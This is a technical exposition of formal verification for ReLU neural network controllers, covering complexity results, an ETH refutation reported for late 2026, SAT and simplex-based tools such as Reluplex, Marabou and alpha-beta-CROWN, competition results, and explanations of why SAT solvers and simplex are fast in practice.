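1. Within each region found so far, the earlier layers compute a linear function of the input. Use this function to find the hyperplanes along which the neurons of the next layer switch.
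2. Cut the region along these hyperplanes. Discard pieces with no interior, and store the inequalities and the linear function of every piece that remains.
3. After the last hidden layer, solve one linear program per region for each output inequality.

Every hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about nᵈ, where n is the width of the widest layer. A network with ℓ layers (hidden and output) has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, so the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length of the input.

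The bound rises steeply with depth. A controller with four inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons could have up to 6.7 × 10¹⁸ regions, and checking them at the same speed would take over 200 million years.

Unrolling the closed loop makes the network deeper in the same way. If a controller like the unicycle's ran for 50 steps with a linear plant, the same calculation would give an upper bound of about 10⁴⁷⁰ regions in the unrolled network. An actual system may have far fewer, because the bound assumes that every cut divides every region as finely as possible.

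Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network ever outputs a positive number is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. Having few inputs therefore makes the problem easier only if the network is also shallow.

### Can the number of inputs leave the exponent?

For a fixed number of inputs d and layers ℓ, n^((ℓ−1)d) is polynomial in n, but its degree increases with d. With one hidden layer, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the bound by 16 for four inputs and by about 1,000 for ten inputs. A running time of the form f(d) times a fixed polynomial would be much better, because the number of inputs would then contribute only a constant factor. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*.

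Some questions about networks are tractable when the number of input variables, d, is small. For one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide in time (d+1)ᵈ times a polynomial whether two different inputs ever give the same output. With four input variables, the factor (d+1)ᵈ is 625, no matter how many neurons the network has.

Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist for verification. They prove that deciding whether a network with ℓ layers ever outputs a positive number is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the number of inputs. The *W-hierarchy* ranks problems with a parameter k by translating them into logic circuits of bounded depth. A problem is in W[t] if it can be translated into deciding whether such a circuit has a satisfying input with exactly k ones, where no path through the circuit contains more than t gates with three or more inputs. Researchers believe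 that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable, and verification is already W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer (ℓ = 2).

The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Sälzer and Lange's translation needs an input for every variable of the formula, but in this proof the number of inputs may depend only on k, not on the number of nodes.

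Froese and colleagues therefore use one input per colour, whose value selects a node. They number the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21. For example, an edge between nodes 2 and 8 has the sum 10, and no other pair adds up to 10. The network contains narrow spikes, each built from three ReLU neurons. One group of spikes contributes 1 for every input that equals the number of a node of the right colour. Another contributes 1 for every pair of inputs whose sum equals that of an edge between the two colours.

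With three colours there are three inputs and three pairs, so the largest possible output is 6 if the graph has a suitable set of nodes and at most 5 otherwise. The output layer subtracts 5, so some input makes the network's output positive exactly when such a set exists. In deeper networks, the extra layers can evaluate alternating levels of "and" and "or", so each additional layer raises the problem one level in the hierarchy.

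Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard and W[ℓ−1]-hard, because even a very rough approximation would distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one. A tool can always compute some over-approximation quickly, but unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result close to the true range for every network.

### Checking whether one zonotope contains another

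The same result applies to checking whether one *zonotope* lies inside another. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of line segments, called its *generators*, and many reachability tools store reachable sets in this form. A tool may need this check, for instance, to find out whether a new reachable set adds any states to an earlier one.

The connection with networks comes from measuring how far a set extends in each direction. A zonotope that starts at the origin and has generators a₁, …, aₙ extends in direction x as far as

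ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x),

because each generator adds its full length if it points towards x and nothing otherwise. This is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. A zonotope Z lies inside Z′ exactly when Z extends no further than Z′ in any direction. So containment holds exactly when the network for Z minus the network for Z′ never outputs a positive number.

For example, let Z′ be the square with generators (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let Z be the segment from the origin to (1, −1). The difference of the two networks is

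ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

At x = (0, −1) the difference equals 1, so Z extends below the square and is not inside it. For the segment from the origin to (1, 1), the first term becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and the difference is never positive, because this segment is a diagonal of the square.

Researchers already knew that containment is co-NP-hard. Froese and colleagues add that deciding non-containment is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension of the space. The straightforward method lists the corners of Z, at most about n^(d−1) of them, and checks each with a linear program. The difficulty arises because generators describe the outer set. If linear inequalities describe it instead, as they usually do for a goal or an unsafe set, the test is easy because it only requires computing how far Z extends in the direction of each inequality.

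### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In September 2026, Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all regions is essentially the best possible method. For any fixed number of layers, no algorithm can reduce the exponent d to something that grows more slowly than d, provided that the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) holds. ETH, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any function that grows more slowly than n. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP because it also rules out many running times between polynomial and exponential.

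ETH is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation by one of the company's internal models. The proof gives an algorithm that counts all satisfying assignments of a 3SAT formula, and so also determines whether there are any. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, OpenAI's manuscript proves a running time with the exponent

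O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The version formalised in the proof checker Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either one refutes ETH.

A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an independent refutation, also formalised in Lean. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points to Shiva Kintali's simplified version of OpenAI's proof.

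None of this speeds up verification. Exhaustive search has the exponent n, and OpenAI's algorithm multiplies that exponent by a factor that shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the factor log log n / √(log n) is 1 for n = 2¹⁶, 0.75 for n = 2⁶⁴ and 0.31 for n = 2¹⁰²⁴. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from the manuscript's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

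The theoretical gain also does not carry over automatically to other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of graph problems whose natural translation into a logical formula needs about n·log n variables, which is already too many for the new bound to help. A direct translation of a ReLU network has a similar problem, because it represents the network's arithmetic bit by bit and so needs many Boolean variables per neuron.

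### Which hardness results remain

The refutation of ETH removes the support for the running-time lower bounds that Froese and colleagues derived from it. These bounds describe how running time depends on the number of inputs in network verification, on the dimension in zonotope containment, and on the number of layers when the number of inputs is fixed. The refutation also removes the argument that trying all patterns is close to optimal for networks with k ReLU neurons. That argument combined ETH with the one-hidden-layer translation, which turns a 3SAT formula into a network with only 2n + m ReLU neurons. The lower bounds may still be true, and nobody has derived a faster verification algorithm from the refutation, but whether one exists is again an open question.

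Verification is still NP-complete, because the proof is a reduction from 3SAT and does not depend on how long 3SAT takes to solve. The W[ℓ−1]-hardness and the hardness of zonotope containment still hold for the same reason. Their implications for algorithms depend on the weaker conjectures that P ≠ NP and that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. ETH implies both conjectures, so its refutation removes one argument for them but disproves neither.

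*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990, and derives new lower bounds from it. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. An algorithm that runs in time 2^(L^0.99) would refute it. The new algorithms do not come close to that, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L.

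## How do SAT solving and the simplex method answer questions about a network?

Most controllers have too many activation patterns to solve a linear program for each one, so practical tools rule out large groups of patterns at once. Many early tools did this by combining a SAT solver, which searches through the on/off choices, with the simplex method, which solves the linear programs that these choices produce.

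### Clause learning

A SAT solver looks for values that make every clause of a formula true. Take four clauses:

1. not A or not C or D
2. not C or E
3. not D or not E
4. B or C

The solver starts by guessing, which SAT researchers call *deciding*. Suppose it sets A to true and then B to true. Neither guess forces the value of another variable, so it makes a third guess and sets C to true.

The solver can now *propagate*. Only D can still make clause 1 true, so D must be true. Clause 2 then forces E to be true in the same way. But this makes clause 3 false, which is a conflict.

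The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Clause 3 failed because D and E were both true. D followed from A and C, and E followed from C alone. So A and C can never both be true, and the solver adds this as a *learned clause*:

5. not A or not C

The conflict did not depend on the guess about B, so the solver *backjumps* to the point just after it set A, undoing the guesses about C and B. Clause 5 now forces C to be false, and clause 4 forces B to be true. If the solver then guesses that D is true, clause 3 forces E to be false, and every clause holds.

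In a larger formula, there might be 20 irrelevant guesses between A and C. A solver that only backtracked could reach the same contradiction once for each of their 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. The learned clause prevents these repeats. If a conflict arises when no guesses are left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published the search with propagation in 1962. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah added clause learning in the 1990s with their solver GRASP.

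### The simplex method

The simplex method solves linear programs. For example, the task might be to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The points that satisfy these inequalities form a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). A linear function on such a region reaches its maximum at a corner, so the simplex method moves from corner to corner.

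It first introduces *slack variables*, s and t, which measure how much room each inequality has left:

s = 4 − x − y

t = 3 − x

value = 3x + 2y

No variable may be negative. The variables on the right-hand side, x and y, are zero at the current corner, so the method starts at (0, 0) with the value 0.

Increasing x raises the value fastest. It can increase to 3, where t reaches zero. The method then exchanges x and t, a step called a *pivot*, by solving the second equation for x and substituting the result into the others:

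x = 3 − t

s = 1 + t − y

value = 9 − 3t + 2y

This is the corner (3, 0), with the value 9. Increasing y now helps, until s reaches zero at y = 1. A second pivot gives

y = 1 + t − s

value = 11 − t − 2s.

The method has reached (3, 1), where the value is 11. Since s and t cannot be negative, the last equation proves that 11 is the maximum.

Answering a verification query often requires only checking whether a solution exists, not finding a maximum. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a variant of the simplex method that does this. Every variable has a lower and an upper bound, and all variables start at zero, which satisfies the equations but may not satisfy the bounds. The method picks a variable that is out of bounds and pivots so that the variable can move back within them. If no other variable has room to move in the direction needed, the linear program has no solution.

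### Joining the two in an SMT solver

In an SMT solver, the SAT part assigns each neuron a phase (active or inactive), and the simplex part checks each assignment. For example, in the one-neuron system, the state x starts between −1 and 1, the neuron's output is y = ReLU(x), and the next state is x − 0.5y. The query is whether the next state can be 0.6 or more.

The SAT part first guesses that the neuron is active. This adds x ≥ 0 and y = x, so the next state is 0.5x. Since x is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.5, and the linear program has no solution. The solver learns the clause "the neuron is not active", which forces the inactive phase. This adds x ≤ 0 and y = 0, so the next state is x itself, which is at most 0, and the linear program again has no solution. No guesses are left to undo, so the solver has proved that the next state is always below 0.6.

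With many neurons, the gain comes from contradictions that involve only a few of them. If 20 neurons are unstable and the simplex part finds that the phases assigned to two of them contradict each other, one learned clause excludes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns.

General-purpose SMT solvers still did poorly on networks. Katz and colleagues tested four of them on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLU neurons, writing each ReLU as an if-then-else expression. With a four-hour limit per query, Yices and MathSat answered two each, while CVC4 and Z3 answered none. Katz and colleagues blame the solvers' exact arithmetic and their lack of direct support for ReLU.

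### Reluplex

Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", postpones choosing phases. It represents each neuron by two variables, the weighted sum and the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, just as simplex temporarily allows variables to be out of bounds.

Suppose we ask whether the one-neuron system's next state can be 0.4 or more. In this system, x is also the neuron's weighted sum.

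1. All variables start at zero. The next state is too low, so a pivot rewrites the equation as x = next + 0.5y, and Reluplex sets the next state to 0.4. This gives x = 0.4 and y = 0.
2. All bounds now hold, but the output should be ReLU(0.4) = 0.4. Reluplex repairs the pair by setting y to 0.4. The equation then moves x to 0.6, and the pair disagrees again.
3. Further repairs move x to 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and 0.7875. It gets ever closer to 0.8 but never reaches it.
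4. After five repairs of the same pair, Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. In the active case y = x, and simplex finds the solution x = 0.8.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five repairs by experiment. Without a limit, the repairs could go on forever, as they would here. In other problems, such as a worked example with two hidden neurons, Reluplex finds a suitable input through repairs alone, without any split.

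*Bound tightening* makes the split unnecessary here too. In the equation x = next + 0.5y, the next state is at least 0.4 and y is at least 0, so x is at least 0.4. The neuron must therefore be active, and Reluplex can replace it with y = x.

The same reasoning answers the query with 0.6. The equation gives x ≥ 0.6, so the neuron is active and y ≥ 0.6. Putting this bound on y into the equation gives x ≥ 0.9, and repeating the step gives x ≥ 1.05. This contradicts x ≤ 1, so no solution exists.

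Reluplex also backjumps. If it has made eight nested splits and a contradiction depends only on the first five, it undoes the last three at once. In Katz and colleagues' experiments with 300-neuron networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for tighter bounds to fix the phases of all the others.

### Planet, Marabou and NeuralSAT

Rüdiger Ehlers's tool Planet, also from 2017, gives the linear program some information about neurons whose phase is still open. If a neuron's weighted sum s lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

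y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, and the graph of ReLU runs along two of its sides. For the one-neuron system, where l = −1 and u = 1, this *triangle relaxation* is

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5.

Since y ≥ x, the next state x − 0.5y is at most 0.5x, which is at most 0.5. One linear program can therefore rule out 0.6 without fixing any phase. In a larger network, Planet can often find a contradiction after fixing only a few phases. It then adds a learned clause that excludes the combination of phases that caused the contradiction.

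The triangle is not always enough. The NP-hardness proof by Sälzer and Lange uses the gadget ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which outputs 0 only if x is 0 or 1. For any x between 0 and 1, the two triangles allow the ReLU outputs to add up to ½, so the relaxed gadget can output 0. A solver has to split to exclude these values of x.

Katz and colleagues released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in 2019. It accepts any piecewise-linear activation function and has its own simplex solver. It derives bounds from the network's layers as well as from the simplex equations. A parallel mode divides the input set into parts and subdivides any part that takes too long.

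Marabou 2.0, from 2024, added a new way to search for the phases. Under the triangle relaxation, a neuron's output is correct exactly when y = 0 or y = s. The tool chooses one of these two equations for each neuron and uses a linear program to minimise the total error. If the total is zero, it has found a real solution. Otherwise it changes some of the choices and tries again, splitting a neuron if repeated attempts fail. Marabou 2.0 can also produce proof certificates that a separate program can check.

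NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, follows the SMT design more closely. It combines clause learning with a solver that checks each set of phases using an over-approximation of the network (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to the convolutional networks common in image processing.

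### The mixed-integer encoding

Another approach is to hand the whole problem to an optimiser for *mixed-integer linear programs*, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange give an encoding for a neuron with weighted sum s and output y. It adds a variable r for the amount by which the sum is below zero, and a variable z that must be 0 or 1:

y − r = s, y ≥ 0, r ≥ 0,

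y ≤ M⁺(1 − z), r ≤ M⁻z.

The constants M⁺ and M⁻ must be large enough that s always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺, so these constraints are called *big-M* constraints. If z = 0, then r = 0 and y = s, so the neuron is active. If z = 1, then y = 0 and the neuron is inactive. Sälzer and Lange point out that suitable constants are guaranteed to exist only if every input has a limited range.

The optimiser uses a method called *branch and bound*. It first allows z to be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If that program has no solution, neither phase is possible. Otherwise the optimiser may have to examine the cases z = 0 and z = 1 separately.

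Its efficiency depends on the choice of M. For the one-neuron system, M⁺ = M⁻ = 1 is large enough. Adding the last two inequalities gives y + r ≤ 1. Since r = y − x, this means y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is the upper side of the triangle. With M⁺ = M⁻ = 100, the same calculation gives only y ≤ 0.5x + 50, which is useless for x between −1 and 1.

In the test with eight queries, Katz and colleagues also tried the commercial optimiser Gurobi. It solved three queries in a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast only when it did not have to split. Katz and colleagues used a very large M, which may have put Gurobi at a disadvantage.

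### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

Solving a linear program for every case is slow when a network has many thousands of neurons. The verifier α,β-CROWN mostly avoids this by carrying linear bounds through the network and splitting the problem into cases only if the bounds are too loose [Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*].

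In the one-neuron system, an upper bound on the next state x − 0.5y requires a lower bound on y. For any α between 0 and 1, the line y ≥ αx is a valid one, so

next state ≤ (1 − 0.5α)x ≤ 1 − 0.5α.

With α = 0 the bound is 1, and with α = 1 it is 0.5. The tool adjusts α step by step to improve the bound, and any α above 0.8 is enough to prove that the next state stays below 0.6.

The parameter β makes use of splits. Suppose the tool has split the neuron and is looking at the inactive case, in which the next state is x and x ≤ 0. The input range from −1 to 1 alone gives an upper bound of 1. But if x ≤ 0 and β ≥ 0, then −βx is never negative, so

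next state ≤ x − βx = (1 − β)x,

and β = 1 lowers the bound to 0.

A graphics processor can compute such bounds for many cases at once. For networks with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input set instead of the neurons. For smaller networks, it can also use the mixed-integer encoding, taking the constants M from bounds it has already computed.

### The ACAS Xu networks, 2017 and 2025

The 300-neuron networks in these experiments belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and advises either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its 45 networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes.

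Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks, for a total of 171 queries. One property is that a network's advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested in a total of just under eight hours. For another property, it found an input on which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

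Reluplex answered 166 of the queries in about ten days of computing and ran out of time on five. The slowest answer took 50 hours. For the property that needed the most splits, Reluplex made about 37,000 per network, compared with 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

The 2025 competition included 186 queries on the same ACAS Xu networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, answered all of them, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since the tools ran on machines with either 64 processor cores or a graphics processor. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now shows MATLAB users how to verify these networks.

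### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for open-loop verification. A tool scores 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing doesn't pay. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries, many about image classifiers that are far larger than typical controllers. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four highest-scoring tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

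| Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of the queries, and Vibecheck came a close second. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques in this section with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. NeuralSAT, the tool closest to a classical SMT solver, had come second in 2025. The organisers conclude that branch and bound with linear bounds on graphics processors works best, as it did the year before.

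SuperSimple searches for violations and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but proved only 27% as many properties. Its totals are lower partly because it was run on fewer benchmarks, but the difference between the two percentages suggests that splitting matters mainly for proofs.

One benchmark consists of 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into networks much as in the NP-hardness proof. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances, and PyRAT solved 59.

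Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it still failed to answer 2,994 of them, or about 5%. For the hardest classifier, the failure rate was 14%.

### Several control steps in one query

These tools can also check a closed loop over a fixed number of steps if the plant follows a linear difference equation. *Unrolling* writes out every step with its own variables:

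u₀ = N(x₀), x₁ = Ax₀ + Bu₀,

u₁ = N(x₁), x₂ = Ax₁ + Bu₁,

and so on, where the matrices A and B describe the plant. The plant contributes only linear equations, which simplex handles directly, while each step adds another copy of the network.

Analyzing two steps of the one-neuron system requires two neurons, one for each step. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the state after the first step and, by the same argument, 0.25 after the second. Ten steps require ten neurons, which have 1,024 conceivable on/off patterns. Only two of these occur for nonzero states, because positive states stay positive and negative states do not change. The relaxation gives an upper bound of about 0.001 after the tenth step without any splits.

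Queries grow much faster with realistic controllers. Fifty steps with a 500-neuron controller make a query with 25,000 ReLU neurons, over 80 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. Later copies also tend to have more unstable neurons, because the bounds on the state usually get looser with each step. Even two copies can be too many. Katz and colleagues used two copies of a network to try to prove that similar inputs always give similar outputs over the whole input space, and succeeded only on small networks.

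Until recently, the competition's file format could not express a query that uses the same network several times, so developers had to unroll the loop into one large network themselves. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new version of the format, VNN-LIB 2.0, removes this restriction.

A certificate can make unrolling unnecessary. In the competition's *cersyve* benchmark, the certificate is a second network that marks a region of states as safe. The verifier has to prove that this region contains no forbidden state and that one step from any state in the region stays inside it. A system that starts in the region is then safe for unlimited time. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving six certificates correct and finding errors in the other six. The difficult part is then training a network that is a correct certificate.

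### Why nonlinear differential equations do not fit

Unrolling requires an equation for the state at the next sampling time. If the differential equation is linear and the control input stays constant between samples, an exact linear formula gives that state. For a pendulum, whose acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, no finite list of linear equations gives the exact next state.

Developers can replace the plant with a model that a network verifier accepts. In another control benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to imitate the motion of a drone, so that controller and plant together contain only ReLU neurons. A proof then applies to the imitation, and it holds for the drone's differential equation only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the equation.

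Some verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, accept sines and other nonlinear functions directly, so they can handle nonlinear difference equations. But a difference equation obtained by taking a small time step, such as

new angle = angle + δ · angular velocity,

only approximates the motion. It also describes the state only at the sampling times, and a system might enter the unsafe set and leave it again between two samples. To prove safety for a nonlinear differential equation, a tool needs a separate method that encloses all of the plant's solutions over each whole sampling interval.

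## Why are SAT solvers and the simplex method usually fast?

These tools rely on SAT solvers and the simplex method, both of which can take exponential time. A SAT solver may try exponentially many combinations of values, and the simplex method may pass through exponentially many corners of the feasible region. In practice both are usually fast, and researchers can explain this better for simplex than for SAT.

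### Large easy formulas and small hard ones

SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, many of which come from checking hardware and software. One source is bounded model checking, which encodes the behaviour of a digital system over a fixed number of steps as a single formula, much as unrolling does for a control loop. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey of the field, early formulas of this kind had tens of thousands of variables, and solvers with clause learning were up to 100 times faster on them than any other approach. The blog post *SAT Solvers* (2009) reports that the model-checking pioneer Ed Clarke and others said at a workshop that their solvers easily handled every formula that arose naturally.

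The same solvers fail on some much smaller formulas. A random 3SAT formula with several hundred variables can be too hard if it has about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which roughly half of such formulas are satisfiable. Formulas that describe an attack on a cipher are also hard, because ciphers are designed to resist attacks.

Malik and Zhang (2009) argue that SAT solvers exploit the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances", meaning that nobody designed these formulas to be difficult. This is plausible, but it does not identify which property of the formulas makes them easy to solve.

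### What proof complexity explains

Clause learning has a limit that no clever guessing can overcome. Every learned clause follows from earlier clauses by *resolution*, a rule that takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation, and joins what remains of them. In the last section's example, the solver learned "not A or not C". Resolution derives this clause in two steps:

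- "not D or not E" and "not C or E" give "not C or not D".
- "not C or not D" and "not A or not C or D" give "not A or not C".

When a solver shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof. If every resolution proof of a formula is exponentially long, the solver needs exponential time.

The standard example is the *pigeonhole principle*. The formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes with no two sharing a hole. For 21 pigeons and 20 holes, it has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. Counting shows at once that this is impossible, but resolution cannot count efficiently. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that these formulas require exponentially long resolution proofs, as Buss (2018) recalls in the slides *(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness*. Some solvers avoid the problem with a separate routine that recognises counting constraints.

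Proof complexity also partly explains why clause learning helps. For some formulas, reusing learned clauses allows an exponentially shorter proof than backtracking alone.

However, the existence of a short proof does not explain how solvers find it. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that it is NP-hard to find a resolution proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

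### Hidden structure

Most researchers believe that industrial formulas have some hidden structure from which solvers benefit without explicitly looking for it. They have proposed several candidates.

One possible explanation is *community structure*. A formula defines a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. In industrial formulas, the variables tend to form clusters with many edges inside them and few between them, perhaps because engineers build chips and programs from modules. Solvers tend to finish sooner on formulas with clear clusters, but this is only a correlation. A hundred pigeonhole formulas that share no variables form perfect clusters when combined, yet the combined formula is no easier than a single one.

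A *backdoor* is a small set of variables such that, whatever values they take, a fast procedure such as propagation can settle the rest of the formula. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 15, checking 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cases is enough to solve it. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced the idea in 2003 and found a backdoor of about a dozen variables in a planning problem with several thousand.

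Backdoors, unlike community structure, give a mathematical guarantee, but it applies to algorithms that search for a backdoor and then use it. Clause-learning solvers do not search for one, so the guarantee does not explain their speed.

*Mergeability* concerns the length of learned clauses. Resolving "A or B or C" with "not A or D or E" gives the four-variable clause "B or C or D or E". If the two clauses have a part in common, as "A or B or C" and "not A or B or D" do, the result is the shorter clause "B or C or D". Short clauses rule out more combinations and force values sooner. When researchers generated random formulas with more and more of these overlapping pairs, the average solving time fell. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the property and observed the effect. The experiment does not show how much mergeability contributes in industrial formulas,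 which differ from random ones in many other ways.

Moshe Vardi complained in an editor's letter in Communications of the ACM (2014) that nobody understood why the solvers' heuristics work so well. Theorists had proved that current algorithms need exponential time on certain families of formulas, and practitioners "simply shrug at such bounds". Vardi called for a new complexity theory that captures difficulty in practice, and for experiments designed to understand solvers as well as rank them. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* reports some progress since then but still lists the reason for SAT solving's success as an open question.

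### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested whether faster computers could instead explain why SAT solvers are usually fast. They ran old and new solvers on 200 formulas, using a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
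|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers settled 94 formulas on average on the old computer, and the old solvers settled 80 on the new one. Both groups reached 124 if we count every formula that at least one of a group's three solvers settled. Fichte and colleagues therefore see no clear winner, only a slight advantage for the new software. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

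Hardware and software progress also reinforce each other. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 formulas on average. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but together they added 138. One likely reason is that developers tune their solvers to the memory and processors of their time. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one.

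The experiment also included solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without optimizing them for particular hardware. On the 2019 computer, his plain backtracking solver solved 4 formulas and his clause-learning solver solved 98. Simplifying the formulas beforehand raised these numbers to 45 and 104. Clause learning made a large difference even when the programmer and the computer were the same.

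### Klee and Minty's cube

The simplex method also has a reputation for being fast in practice. Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of pivots in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast," Huiberts says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize*.

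In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the method can nevertheless take exponentially many steps. Their example is a slightly squashed cube. In three dimensions, one version of it is to maximise x₃ subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4

x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4.

At each corner, every variable is at its lower or upper limit, so there are eight corners. Suppose the method always chooses the first variable in the list whose change would increase x₃, a choice known as Bland's rule. Starting from the origin, it takes this path:

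(0, 0, 0) → (1, 1/4, 1/16) → (1, 3/4, 3/16) → (0, 1, 1/4) → (0, 1, 3/4) → (1, 3/4, 13/16) → (1, 1/4, 15/16) → (0, 0, 1).

Each step increases x₃, but the method takes seven steps and visits every corner, even though a single edge connects the first corner to the last.

In d dimensions, the same rule takes 2^d − 1 steps. For 50 variables and 100 inequalities, that is about 10¹⁵ pivots, or 36 years at a million pivots a second. The rule from the last section's example, which increases the variable that raises the value fastest, also takes exponentially many steps on a rescaled cube. Researchers have since found bad examples for almost every major pivot rule.

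### Smoothed analysis

In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers proved that simplex needs only polynomially many pivots on average for random linear programs. But real linear programs do not look random. *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (Spielman and Teng, 2001) proposed a compromise in which an adversary chooses a linear program and each of its numbers is then changed by a small random amount. The *smoothed complexity* is the expected running time after this change, for the adversary's worst choice.

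More precisely, the program has d variables and n inequalities, scaled so that the coefficients and right-hand side of each inequality form a vector of length at most 1. Each of these numbers then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of simplex needs a number of pivots that is polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. Their bound was of the order of

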